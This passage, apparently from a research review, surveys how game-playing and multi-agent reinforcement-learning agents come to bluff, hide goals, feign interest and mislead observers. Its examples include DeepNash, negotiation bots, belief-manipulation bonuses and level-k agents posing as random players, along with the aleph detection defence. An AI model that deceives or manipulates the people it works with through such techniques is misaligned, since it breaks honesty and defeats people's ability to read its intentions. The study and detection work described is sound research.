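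In self-play, players often cycle through strategies without settling. In matching pennies, for example, two players each show heads or tails; the first wins if the coins match and the second wins if they differ. If the first player favours heads, the second learns to show tails. The first then moves to tails, the second switches to heads, and the cycle continues. DeepNash's learning rule, Regularised Nash Dynamics, stops this by repeating three steps.

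It first adjusts the reward using a reference policy:

adjusted reward = game reward − η log[π(a) / π_ref(a)] + η log[π′(b) / π′_ref(b)]

Here π(a) is the probability with which the player chooses its action a, π′(b) is the same for the opponent's action b, and η sets the strength of the adjustment. A player's reward falls when it chooses an action more often than the reference policy does, and rises when the opponent does so. In the second step, the player learns from the adjusted rewards, choosing an action more often if its reward is above the player's average and less often if it is below. With this adjustment, learning settles at a single point. In the third step, the policies at that point become the new reference, and the steps repeat.

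Perolat and colleagues illustrate the rule with η = 0.2 and a reference policy in which both players show heads 99.9 percent of the time. After the first round of learning, the first player shows heads 89.6 percent of the time and the second player 26.3 percent. These policies become the new reference, and the next round ends at about 47 and 39 percent. Later rounds approach the equilibrium of 50 percent each. The adjustment changes the reward during training but does not add any reward for misleading the opponent.

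In April 2022 DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the Gravon website, which placed it third in the site's rankings. Perolat and colleagues describe three bluffs from its games against people:

- DeepNash chased an 8 with a Scout. The opponent took the Scout for the 10 and brought up a Spy to ambush it, and the Scout captured the Spy. As Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information*, point out, DeepNash had already lost its only 9, so the 10 was the only remaining piece that could safely chase an 8.
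- DeepNash moved its real 10 in a way that made the opponent think it was a weaker piece. The opponent attacked it with an 8 and lost the 8.
- DeepNash moved a Scout close to the enemy 10, as a player would move a Spy. A few moves later this allowed its 7 to capture a 5.

DeepNash also gave up material advantage to keep its pieces secret. In one position it could have taken a 6 with its 9, but its policy gave that move zero probability, likely because the capture would have revealed the 9. In another it was down a 7 and an 8 but knew where the opponent's best pieces were. It estimated its chance of winning that game at about 70 percent, and it won.

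These examples show that such play can arise without a reward for it, but not how often it does. Perolat and colleagues picked the games to illustrate the agent's abilities, and say they use words like "deception" as a human observer naturally might. They also inferred the opponents' beliefs from the opponents' moves.

### Stratego after DeepNash

DeepNash is no longer the strongest Stratego agent, and its ranking on Gravon overstated its strength. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, note that most players had left Gravon by the time DeepNash played there, and that the remaining opponents did not know they were playing a program with a fixed strategy. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, including games against most of the highest-ranked players it met.

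Sokota and colleagues' agent, Ataraxos, beat four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer with 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses and knew that the agent would not adapt to him. Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000, compared with an estimated $3 million or more for DeepNash.

Ataraxos also learns through self-play. Training penalises it for straying too far from random play, and this penalty and the size of its updates both shrink as training goes on, which prevents the circling seen in matching pennies. A second network learns to predict the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, Ataraxos uses these predictions to generate possible boards, plays out its options on them and adjusts its policy for that one decision.

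Ataraxos bluffs even though its second network predicts the opponent's pieces, not what the opponent thinks Ataraxos has. Players found its pieces unusually hard to identify. They reported that it used some bluffs less often than people do, and used others that people consider too risky. It surrounds its Flag with Bombs only about two-thirds of the time, so an opponent who finds a cluster of Bombs cannot be sure that the Flag is inside.

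### Feigned interest in a negotiation

A bluff in poker or Stratego is a move, but in 2017 Mike Lewis and colleagues at Facebook, now Meta, trained agents that negotiated in English. Two players had to divide a few books, hats and balls. Each player could see only what the items were worth to them, and the full set was worth 10 points to each. If they failed to agree, both got nothing.

Lewis and colleagues first trained agents to imitate negotiations between people. The agents then practised against a fixed copy of the imitating agent, with their final points as the reward. The researchers measured the points, how often the players reached a deal, and whether a different split would have made one player better off without hurting the other. Agents trained for points bargained harder than those that only imitated people, and human partners walked away from them more often.

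Some of the agents feigned interest in an item that was worth nothing to them and later "conceded" it. Suppose an agent values each of two books at 5 and a hat at nothing, while its partner values each book at 3 and the hat at 4. If the agent asks only for the books, the partner may propose taking the hat and one book, which leaves the agent with 5 points. If the agent first demands the hat as well, it can give up the hat in exchange for both books. The agent then gets all 10 points, and the partner gets 4 and thinks the agent has made a sacrifice.

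*AI Deception* reports that Lewis and colleagues concluded their agents had "learnt to deceive without any explicit human design". The agents were not rewarded for feigning interest itself, but they had started by imitating people, who may have done it too. They are therefore weaker evidence that reward alone can produce such behaviour than DeepNash, which learned without any human games. Lewis and colleagues also found the behaviour by reading conversations and did not count how often it occurred.

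### Is an equilibrium bluff deception?

Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*, regard randomising as unpredictability, not as deception in itself. They define non-deceptive play as following a fixed strategy, which may be random, that the opponent knows. Optimal play in Kuhn poker meets this definition. The first player could announce "I bet every King and a third of my Jacks" and still expect to lose only 1/18 per hand. An opponent who holds the Queen and sees a bet will correctly estimate a one-in-four chance of a bluff. They can then fold without having been fooled, because folding and calling are equally good.

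*AI Deception* counts bluffing as deception, which it defines as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. It also considers whether people would call the same behaviour deceptive in a human. In one of its examples, Pluribus did not have the best cards but made a large bet that scared the other players into folding.

A hand of Kuhn poker supports this view. Before the first player bets, the opponent, who holds the Queen, thinks the first player is equally likely to have the Jack or the King. After the bet, the opponent thinks the King is 75 percent likely. If the first player has the Jack, the bet has moved the opponent's belief away from the truth, and the first player profits if the opponent folds.

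The disagreement is partly about whether to judge one bet or the whole strategy. The word "systematically" suggests judging the strategy. At equilibrium the first player makes three honest bets for every bluff, so an opponent who knows this makes no systematic error. But Ahmadi and colleagues chose their definition to study players who build up an expectation over many rounds and then break it. The definition also assumes that the opponent knows the strategy, and people playing Pluribus or DeepNash did not. The player who lost a Spy to a Scout seems to have acted on a false belief, even though DeepNash was trained to approach an equilibrium.

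Feigned interest is easier to classify because it works only if the partner is wrong about how the agent negotiates. If the partner knew that the agent began by demanding things it did not want, giving up the hat would no longer look like a sacrifice, and the partner would have no reason to give up a book in return. The Kuhn bluff, by contrast, is worth just as much after the player has announced how often it bluffs.

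## Rewarding agents for hiding or misrepresenting their role

DeepNash and the poker programs bluff because bluffing helps them win. Some researchers instead add an intrinsic reward for misleading people or other agents, so the learner is rewarded for doing so even if it goes on to lose. Two forerunners of this design rewarded agents for something slightly different, one for revealing little about their goal and the other for changing what other agents do.

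### Keeping a goal secret

Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, trained an agent called Alice, who knows which of two goals carries a reward. A second agent, Bob, has to infer the goal by watching her. Alice trains alone, before she meets Bob, and maximises:

J = E[r] + β I(A; G | S)

E[r] is her expected reward. I(A; G | S) is the mutual information between her action A and the goal G in state S, which measures how much her action reveals about the goal to someone who can see where she is. She learns to signal the goal if β is positive and to hide it if β is negative.

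To calculate the information, the method compares Alice's policy for the current goal, π_g, with her average policy over all goals, π₀. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two policies are identical and grows as they differ:

KL(π_g ‖ π₀) = Σ π_g(a|s) log [π_g(a|s) / π₀(a|s)]

At each step, training adds β times this number to her reward. Suppose the goals are on the left and right and equally likely, and Alice steps towards the correct one 90 percent of the time. Her policy averaged over the two goals is 50–50, so the divergence is 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. With β = −0.025, she loses about 0.009 of reward per step. If she walks straight up whatever the goal is, she loses nothing.

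Alice learned to hide her goal on a 5 × 5 grid with the goals in the top corners. She walked up as far as she could before turning toward her goal, which did not slow her down. Bob took about 30 percent longer to reach the goal than he did when she advertised it.

In a second game, each agent needed a key to open a door, and Bob had the shorter route. Alice could fetch the key to the correct door, or hide which door was correct by making a detour to a master key that opened both. With a negative β, she learned to make the detour in about half of the training runs. In those runs, Bob beat or tied with her far less than half the time, compared with nearly always when she took the direct route.

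The method does not model Bob. Strouse and colleagues present this as an advantage, because Alice can train where practice against a real opponent would be expensive or dangerous. But it also means she cannot adapt to what Bob can see or already believes. The penalty falls to zero when her actions reveal nothing about her goal and Bob can guess it no better than chance. It cannot fall further, so Alice gains nothing by making him confident in the wrong goal.

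*Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) distinguishes three deceptive aims. In one of its examples, an adversary tries to identify the real agent in a group that includes decoys. A "diversionary" policy leads the adversary to any wrong answer, while a "targeted" policy leads it to pick a specific decoy chosen by the designer. An "equivocal" policy leads it to rate that decoy and the real agent as equally important.

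### Rewarding influence

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded agents for changing what others do. Agent k's reward is:

r = αe + βc, where c = Σ KL[p(a_j | a_k, s_j) ‖ p(a_j | s_j)]

Here e is the game's reward, and the sum runs over the other agents j. The first distribution gives the probability of each of agent j's actions, given what agent k did. The second averages these probabilities over the actions k might have taken instead. In the basic version, the probabilities come from j's policy. In a later version, k trains a network to predict what the others will do.

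The influence reward was meant to produce cooperation, and it did. In Cleanup, a game in which agents collect apples and clean a river, one agent trained with the reward learned to move only when it was going after an apple. A partner could therefore learn from its movements about apples that the partner could not see. Groups trained with the reward collected more in total than groups trained without it.

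But c measures only how much the other agent's behaviour changes. Suppose an agent points its partner left or right equally often, and the partner follows nine times out of ten. The influence is again about 0.37, whether or not there are apples in that direction. Jaques and colleagues accept that an agent could influence another in a non-cooperative way, but argue that this is less of a problem with explicit messages, because a listener can learn to ignore a speaker who misleads it. Agents that were influenced more by messages also tended to earn more reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in a second game, Harvest. But these agents met repeatedly, and the researchers warn that the result might not hold in one-off encounters, where a liar doesn't risk losing future influence.

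Later work has also used influence for cooperation. For example, *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds a similar bonus to a team's shared reward.

### Bayesian belief manipulation

Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022), in *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, designed a bonus for misleading others about one's role. They call the method Bayesian belief manipulation, and it makes three assumptions:

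- Players who are not deceiving update their beliefs about roles by Bayes' rule, as Vera did with the saboteur.
- Every player knows how each role behaves, but not who has which role.
- Agents consider what another player believes about them, but reason no deeper than that.

The agent needs this reasoning because the same action can look different to different observers. Suppose a red player shoots a general whom the red team wants dead. The shot reveals the shooter's team to a blue player who knows that the shooter can see the general, but it may reveal nothing to a blue player who doesn't know the general is there.

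Agent i therefore has to estimate what player j thinks i has seen. Aitchison and colleagues write this nested estimate as h_iji. Agent i uses it to calculate how an action a would change j's belief in i's true role:

ρ = π_true(a | h_iji) / Σ π_z(a | h_iji) P_ij(z)

The numerator is the probability that a player with i's true role would take the action. The denominator is the average of that probability over all roles z, weighted by how likely i thinks j considers each role. Their ratio, ρ, is a Bayes factor. Multiplying j's old belief in the true role by ρ gives j's new belief. The bonus is −log ρ, which is positive when the action makes the true role look less likely.

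Take a red player whose observer considers red, green and blue equally likely:

| Action | Probability if red | If green | If blue | ρ | Bonus | Belief in red afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 2.57 | −0.94 | 86% |
| Walk to a tree | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.375 | +0.98 | 12.5% |
| Anything else | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.6 | +0.51 | 20% |

For shooting, the denominator is (0.6 + 0.05 + 0.05) / 3 = 0.233, and 0.6 / 0.233 = 2.57. For walking to a tree, it is (0.1 + 0.6 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.267, and 0.1 / 0.267 = 0.375. The bonus almost disappears if the observer is already nearly certain. With a 99 percent belief in red and the rest split equally, walking to a tree earns only about 0.02.

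The table describes a red player who walks to trees only one time in ten. Walking to a tree earns this player a bonus, but averaged over how often it takes each action, the bonus is about −0.3. If red walks to trees more often and observers know it, doing so becomes less convincing. The average bonus is minus the KL divergence between red's policy and what the observer expects from a player of unknown role, so it can never be above zero. It reaches zero only when red takes each action as often as the other roles do on average.

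Strouse and colleagues used the same kind of penalty, but with fixed odds on each goal instead of the observer's beliefs. Red can earn a positive bonus on average only if the observers are wrong about something. The nested estimate makes this possible because red may have seen things that an observer does not know it has seen. Otherwise, a positive average can only come from errors in the estimates.

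### Building the agent

The agent consists of two neural networks, a policy module and a deception module. The policy module receives only what the agent can see. It chooses actions and estimates future reward for each of the three roles, but training adjusts only the outputs for the role the agent is playing. The deception module predicts the other players' roles and actions, and what those players predict about the agent. It learns from the other agents' actual roles, policies and predictions, which the training program can access but a player in a real game could not.

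Aitchison and colleagues simplified the nested estimate by having the module directly predict what another player expects the agent to do in each role, rather than reconstruct everything that player thinks the agent has seen.

The program adds up −log ρ over the other living players, but includes only a random 10 percent of those the agent cannot see, because their estimates are noisy. The full reward is:

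r = r_game + α × bonus

The program rescales the bonus and phases it in over the first 10 million interactions, so that agents can begin learning the game before it takes full effect. The researchers set α to 0.5 for red and zero for everyone else. In early tests, the 0.5 setting made the bonus about a quarter of red's reward.

The trained agent plays without the deception module, so it never calculates ρ during a game. Any deception comes from behaviour its policy learned while the bonus was available.

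### The Rescue the General experiment

Aitchison and colleagues tested the method in a game they created, Rescue the General. One red, one green and four blue soldiers move around a 32 × 32 grid and can see only five or six tiles away. The blue soldiers know the general's direction and must drag him to the edge of the map, which takes at least two of them. Red has to find and kill him. Green harvests trees and is unaffected by what happens to the general. Only red can see which team the other soldiers belong to, and soldiers can communicate only by moving and shooting. Red gets 10 points if the general dies, −10 if blue rescues him and 5 if time runs out.

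The researchers trained eight sets of agents, four with the bonus for red and four without. Blue players assigned an average probability of 0.617 to players' true roles when facing reds trained with the bonus, and 0.707 when facing the other reds. Aitchison and colleagues calculate that a blue player relying only on the number of players in each role would score 0.659. They conclude that the deceptive reds left blue players worse informed than if they had observed nothing.

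That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The 95 percent confidence interval around 0.617 runs from about 0.54 to 0.70, which includes 0.659. The head-count figure is also hard to reproduce. A blue player who knows its own role should give each of the other five a 3/5 chance of being blue and a 1/5 chance each of being red or green. The researchers use geometric averages, and over all six players that average is about 0.45. The comparison between the two groups of reds is better evidence that the bonus confused blue, although their confidence intervals overlap too.

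The bonus raised red's average score only slightly, from −8.71 to −7.21, against opponents from all eight training runs. Given the scoring rules, this means red avoided defeat in roughly 14 to 19 percent of games with the bonus and 6 to 9 percent without it. The advantage appeared only at the end of training. Blue took longer to learn to beat the deceptive reds but eventually did just as well against them.

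The researchers also recorded the bonus each player would have earned if eligible. Red players without the reward did not learn to deceive. Blue players behaved honestly because they had to find teammates for the rescue. Green players started out honest but became increasingly deceptive without being rewarded for it. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that red learned to pose as green, which made blue hostile to green players, so green had to avoid looking green to survive. This can explain green's behaviour only in runs where red posed as green, which the unrewarded reds did not learn to do.

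### Why fooling blue helped red so little

Aitchison and colleagues suggest that reds without the bonus did not learn to deceive either because deception is worth less in this game than the researchers expected, or because an effective deceptive strategy is hard to learn. The second explanation is probably at least partly right, because reds with the bonus scored somewhat better in the game itself, so those without it seem to have missed a better way to play.

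The rules also suggest why deception might not help red much. Red's main problem is finding the general, and a disguise doesn't reveal where he is. Blue has four soldiers who know the general's direction and can rescue him without working out who is red. This would explain why blue eventually won just as often against deceptive reds.

The bonus also doesn't reliably encourage useful deception, because it rewards red for looking less red regardless of which role the observer suspects instead. Walking to a tree raises the observer's belief that red is green to 75 percent. An action that red, green and blue take with probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6 would earn the same +0.98 but make red look blue. Looking blue might let red get close to the general among supposed teammates, while looking green could get it shot. Red can also collect the bonus at every step, even if the observer never acts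 on the mistaken belief. Aitchison and colleagues left open whether a larger α would improve red's results or make it deceive even when that hurts its chances of winning.

*Strategic Concealment of Environment Representations in Competitive Games* (Guan, Maity and Tsiotras, 2025) avoids this problem by giving no separate reward for deception. An attacker crosses a grid using a simplified map that is detailed in some places and coarse in others. A defender watches the first part of the journey, infers which map the attacker has and places a barrier where that map is least useful. The attacker benefits from misleading the defender only if the defender then chooses a less effective barrier. Guan and colleagues calculate the equilibrium directly instead of training agents, and find that the attacker randomises its route to mislead the defender. They call this "purposeful concealment" because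 the attacker hides its map only when that improves its result.

### A second test of the bonus

In *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping*, Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026) retested Bayesian belief manipulation and found that it made agents perform worse. They tested it in Rescue the General, in a coin-collecting game and in Avalon, where two spies try to sabotage the missions of three loyal players.

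Sane and colleagues also tested a replacement, D-BOS, that keeps the model of observers' beliefs but drops the reward for deception. A critic learns to predict game reward from the agent's situation and each observer's belief about its role. D-BOS then calculates how changes to the agent's policy would alter those beliefs over the next k steps, and adjusts the policy towards beliefs for which the critic predicts high reward. An agent can therefore learn to hide its role from an enemy and reveal it to an ally, if that earns more reward. The basic version uses the agent's own view of the game in place of each observer's. In Avalon, they also tried a version that estimates each observer's view separately.

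| Method | Rescue the General, win rate | Avalon, win rate | Coin game, average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game reward only | 0.101 | 0.343 | −4.960 |
| Bayesian belief manipulation | 0.047 | 0.243 | −5.307 |
| D-BOS, 1 step | 0.185 | 0.363 | −5.000 |
| D-BOS, 3 steps | 0.205 | 0.423 | −5.013 |
| D-BOS, 5 steps | 0.066 | 0.413 | −4.227 |
| D-BOS, 1 step, separate views | – | 0.557 | – |
| D-BOS, 3 steps, separate views | – | 0.507 | – |

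Agents trained with the deception bonus won less often than agents trained on the game reward alone in all three games. Sane and colleagues argue that the bonus is short-sighted, because an agent trying to look innocent at every step acts so cautiously that observers notice. Their evidence for this is win rates, and they did not measure what observers believed. The drops in win rate are also uncertain, since each is only about as large as its standard error. In Avalon, the bonus raised the win rate in one training run (0.44, compared with 0.34 without it) and lowered it in the other two (0.15 compared with 0.29, and 0.14 compared with 0.40). Together with the small gain that Aitchison and colleagues found, these results give little reason to expect the bonus to help an agent win.

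The evidence for D-BOS is strongest in Avalon with separate views, where all three runs that looked one step ahead beat every run with the game reward alone. Looking three steps ahead did slightly worse, so modelling each observer separately seems to have mattered more than planning further. In Rescue the General, the three-step win rate was 0.205 with a standard error of 0.138, which is too large to establish an improvement.

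Looking further ahead can also make the beliefs less accurate. Sane and colleagues prove that the total error in an estimated belief after k steps is at most 2kε, where ε is the largest error in the logarithm of an action's probability at any one step. If ε is 0.1, the bound is 0.6 after three steps and 1.0 after five, on a scale where 2 is completely wrong. They use this bound to explain the low win rate at five steps in Rescue the General. All the methods eventually did worse in that game as blue learned to win. The agents trained alongside their opponents, so it is unclear how well the strategies would work against unfamiliar players.

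### Training against an observer

Another way to reward concealment is to train a network to identify the hidden role, then penalize agents when it succeeds. Deka, Luo and colleagues (2021) did this in *Hiding Leader's Identity in Leader-Follower Navigation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, using simulated robots that follow a leader to a destination only the leader knows. They first trained the robots to reach the destination. They then trained a second network to identify the leader from the robots' movements, which it did with 99 percent accuracy. Finally, they trained a new team in which every robot received a penalty of 1 whenever the network picked the correct leader.

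The robots learned to travel as a group, and in one example a follower appeared to lead while the real leader stayed behind. The penalty encourages this deception because the team avoids all of it when the network picks the wrong robot. The team earned slightly less reward for reaching the destination. The network did not keep learning during the final stage, so the robots might have learned only to exploit its particular weaknesses. But Deka and colleagues also showed 50 videos to each of about 30 people per method, and they found the leader harder to identify as well.

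*Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) rewarded agents for correctly predicting what others believe. In its game, a team tries to stay near one of two landmarks, the target, while an adversary tries to infer from the team's movements which one it is. The team's average reward was 1.889 with ordinary training and 2.209 when its agents also learned to state their own beliefs about the game. It rose to 2.760 when they earned a bonus for predicting others' beliefs, while the adversary's reward fell from −15.17 to −17.78. Team members spread out between the landmarks and sometimes swapped places.

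The bonus did not favour false beliefs over true ones, so any incentive to mislead the adversary came from the game's own reward. Oguntola and colleagues describe these results as preliminary, since they come from one simple game. When the adversary received the prediction bonus instead, it moved to a landmark more decisively, and the team's reward dropped to 1.636.

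## Planning through another player's beliefs

Sane and colleagues' D-BOS agents were not rewarded for misleading an observer, but they had to learn through training how the observer's beliefs affected their reward. An agent that already has a good model of another player can calculate this instead. Before acting, it works out what the other player would conclude from each possible move and how that player would then respond. It then chooses the move that leads to the most reward, even if that move is misleading.

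Such an agent needs a theory of mind, the ability to model what another agent believes and wants. *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems* (Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues, 2019) describes one that follows logical rules and does not learn from reward. A deceiver called Donald answers questions from an interrogator called Ivan. Donald tests each possible answer by adding it to the beliefs he attributes to Ivan, deriving what Ivan would infer, and checking whether this is the false conclusion he wants. He then estimates his chance of success by multiplying his estimate of Ivan's trust by his confidence in his own model of Ivan. If these are 0.8 and 0.7, the result is 0.56. A "reckless" Donald tries to deceive if the result is at least 0.25, and a "cautious" one only if it is at least 0.75, so here only the reckless Donald would try.

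Donald deceives because his designers gave him that goal. Nitay Alon, a computer scientist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, and colleagues have studied agents whose only goal is their own reward in the game.

### The interactive POMDP

Alon's agents use the interactive partially observable Markov decision process, or interactive POMDP, a framework that Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011) describe in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, first published in 2005. An ordinary POMDP describes a single agent that cannot see the full state of its environment, so the agent plans with a probability for each possible state and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule.

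Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi illustrate this with a game in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors and a prize worth 10 lies behind the other. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100. Listening gives a reward of −1, and the agent hears the tiger's growl from the correct side 85 percent of the time. After one growl from the left, opening the right-hand door has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, so the agent should listen again. A second growl from the left raises its belief that the tiger is on the left to 97 percent, and the expected reward for opening the right-hand door rises to about 6.7.

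Now add a second agent that can also open doors, after which the tiger moves to a random side. An agent planning with an ordinary POMDP can only treat the second agent as noise. If it assumes a 20 percent chance that someone opened a door between the two growls, its belief reaches only 95 percent and opening the door is worth about 4.8. An agent that models the second agent can do better, because it knows that the second agent had also heard only one growl at that point and that opening a door would lose reward on average. It can therefore assume that the tiger has probably not moved.

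The interactive POMDP makes this reasoning possible by including the other agent in the state. The first agent keeps probabilities over combinations of a physical state and a model of the other agent. The simplest models only describe how the other agent behaves, for example that it picks every action equally often. More sophisticated models, called types, consist of the other agent's beliefs and everything else that determines its choices, such as its possible actions, what it can observe and what it finds rewarding. Its beliefs may include beliefs about the first agent, which is how they become nested.

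The framework also assumes that no agent can see or directly alter another's model. An agent can therefore change another's beliefs, and so deceive it, only by changing what the other observes.

When the other player is the only source of uncertainty, the belief update is:

new weight of (ψ, b′) ∝ Σ old weight of (ψ, b) × P(its action | ψ, b) × P(b′ | b, my action)

Here ψ stands for the other player's fixed characteristics, such as its tastes, and b and b′ are its beliefs before and after the latest move. The sum runs over the possible values of b. The first probability is the usual one in Bayes' rule. The second describes how the player's beliefs changed in response to what it saw.

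The value of an action then includes its effect on those beliefs:

Q(a) = E[r + γ max Q(a′)], calculated with the beliefs the other player will hold after seeing a

*ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) breaks this later effect into three factors: how much the action changes the other player's beliefs, how much those beliefs change its behaviour, and how much its behaviour changes the agent's reward. If any factor is zero, the agent gains nothing by misleading the other player. For example, a poker player gains nothing by bluffing an opponent who never looks at the bets. The formula does not favour false beliefs over true ones, and an agent using it usually reveals what it knows if the players share a goal.

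Nested beliefs could go on forever, so Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi stop them at a fixed depth. Alon and his colleagues number the levels from −1, at which a player has no model of anyone else. A player at level 0 assumes the other is at level −1, a player at level 1 assumes the other is at level 0, and so on. In the saboteur game, Vera was at level 0 when she used Cora's vote to infer her role. Cora was at level 1 if she chose her vote with that inference in mind. Vera would be at level 2 if she expected Cora to do this and discounted the vote.

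A player cannot correctly model one above its own level, because the higher-level player is modelling all of the lower-level player's reasoning, including this attempt. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare the problem to the halting problem, in which self-reference also makes a general solution impossible. Only the higher-level player can therefore predict the other.

### A buyer who hides a taste for oranges

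*A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) puts such players into a three-stage game. First, a buyer walks to an apple or an orange and eats it, gaining its value to the buyer minus the distance walked. A seller, who knows the distances but not the buyer's tastes, watches and then sets a price for each fruit. Finally, the buyer buys one of them. The two values, the two distances and the two prices each add up to 10.

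Suppose the apple is 2 steps away and the orange 8, and the buyer values the apple at 1 and the orange at 9. The players in the simulations choose with some randomness, but here they always take the better option to keep the example simple.

The naive buyer, at level −1, treats each stage separately. The orange gives 9 − 8 = 1 and the apple gives 1 − 2 = −1, so this buyer takes the orange.

The level 0 seller assumes that the buyer is naive. Anyone who walks 8 steps for an orange must value it at 8 or more, so the seller charges just under 8 for it. If the buyer had taken the apple, the seller would have learned only that the buyer values it at 2 or more. All values from 2 to 10 would then be equally likely, and an apple price of m would bring in an average of:

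m × (10 − m)/8 + (10 − m) × (m − 2)/8

The first term is the revenue from buyers who would choose the apple and the second is the revenue from those who would choose the orange. The total is highest when the apple costs 5.5 and the orange 4.5.

The level 1 buyer works through the seller's reasoning before choosing a fruit:

| First choice | First-stage gain | Later price of the orange | Gain from buying it | Total |
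|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | 1 | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Apple | −1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |

The buyer therefore eats an apple it does not want to get a cheaper orange. In the simulations, level 1 buyers almost always took an apple that was within two steps, whatever their tastes. When the apple was far away, they misled the seller more subtly. With the apple 7 steps away, a naive buyer starts to prefer it at a value of 7, but a level 1 buyer did not choose it until its value was about 7.5. The seller then underestimated how much the buyer liked apples and priced them too low.

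The level 2 seller expects these tricks. If nearly every buyer takes a nearby apple, the seller learns almost nothing from the choice, just as Vera learned nothing from Cora's vote once she knew that saboteurs voted like loyal players. The seller ignores the choice and, in the example, charges about 5 for each fruit. But a buyer who walks a long way for a fruit, passing up the chance to mislead the seller, must like it very much, so the seller charges a lot for it.

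A level 1 buyer would take the orange only if it valued the orange at 9.75 or more. If the level 3 buyer honestly takes the orange, the seller therefore concludes that the orange is worth at least that much to the buyer and charges accordingly. The buyer then does better to buy the apple for 0.25, and ends up with a total of 1.75. Taking the apple first yields a total of about 3, so the level 3 buyer behaves much like the level 1 buyer, even though the seller no longer falls for the trick. The seller has no false belief in this case, but the buyer still benefits because the seller does not know what the buyer likes. In the simulations, level 3 buyers found small new ways to deceive the seller mainly when the two fruits were about equally far away.

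Alon and colleagues measured these interactions with the same quantities that Strouse and colleagues used as a penalty, but left them out of the players' reward. The mutual information between the buyer's tastes and first choice was high for naive buyers, especially when the fruits were equally far away. It was much lower for level 1 buyers, especially when one fruit was close. Level 3 buyers could hide only slightly more than level 1 buyers, and only at some distances.

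Two divergences describe the seller's beliefs. The first compares those beliefs before and after the buyer's choice. Level 0 sellers changed their beliefs after every choice, while level 2 sellers changed theirs less, and sometimes not at all. The second compares how the seller thinks the buyer behaves with how the buyer actually behaves. This divergence was large between a level 0 seller and a level 1 buyer, but much smaller between a level 2 seller and a level 3 buyer. The second divergence is the better measure of deception because a buyer's choice can be uninformative without the seller being mistaken.

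The experiment shows that planning for reward is enough to produce deception when an agent has an accurate model of someone with opposing interests. It does not show how an agent would get such a model, because the designers gave each player exact knowledge of how a player one level down thinks. The players calculated their strategies without trial and error.

### Passing for a random player

The buyer makes only one misleading choice. Alon and colleagues (2026) studied a longer deception in a repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender gets 1 unit of money and offers the receiver a share of it, in steps of a tenth. Both keep their shares if the receiver accepts, and get nothing if the receiver refuses.

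The level 0 receiver thinks it may be facing any of three simple senders. One makes random offers. The other two have thresholds of 0.1 and 0.5, the smallest shares they are willing to keep. These two start with very low offers, then offer more after a refusal and less after an acceptance. The receiver's best response to a threshold sender is to keep refusing until the offers improve. Refusing a random sender doesn't improve its later offers, so the receiver should accept any offer it makes.

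A level 1 sender can work this out, and it therefore pretends to be random. Suppose the receiver considers the three types equally likely and the first offer is 0.4. A random sender makes that offer one time in 11. If each threshold sender would open with it only one time in 100, the receiver calculates:

P(random | 0.4) = (1/11) / (1/11 + 1/100 + 1/100) ≈ 0.82

After this generous opening, the sender cuts its offers sharply. A long run of low offers would probably make a person suspicious, but the receiver does not check whether the sequence as a whole looks random, and a random sender is as likely to offer 0.1 as any other amount. Throughout the game, the receiver assigns the highest probability to the sender being random.

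On average, the sender kept 40 percent more than the receiver expected when its threshold was 0.1, and 70 percent more when it was 0.5. These figures measure the receiver's error and do not show whether the sender earned more than it would have by playing honestly.

The trick depends on the receiver believing that random senders exist. Alon and colleagues argue that deception would still occur without them, as long as the sender could imitate another type that the receiver treats more favourably. They also describe the level 0 receiver as deceiving the threshold senders by refusing their offers. This is harder to accept, because those senders have no beliefs about the receiver and only keep track of a range of possible offers. "Manipulation" fits better, since the receiver steers their behaviour without misleading them.

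### Detecting deception without understanding it

The level 0 receiver cannot represent a sender who is pretending to be random, but it could still detect that the sender does not behave as any of the three types in its model should. Alon and colleagues use this idea in a defence they call the aleph (ℵ) mechanism. After each round, the receiver runs two tests on each type.

The first test checks whether the sender's moves are typical of that type. The receiver simulates 200 sequences of offers and compresses each with gzip, a standard program for shrinking files. Repetitive sequences shrink more than varied ones, so a long run of identical offers reveals the pretender. The real sequence passes if its compression ratio falls between two percentiles of the simulated ratios. A parameter δ sets these percentiles. With δ = 0.1, the ratio must fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles.

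The second test does the same for the receiver's total reward, using a parameter ω. Random offers average 0.5, so a receiver who accepts them all expects about 6 units over 12 rounds. An opening offer of 0.4 followed by eleven offers of 0.1 gives the receiver only 1.5 units. An unexpectedly high total also fails the test.

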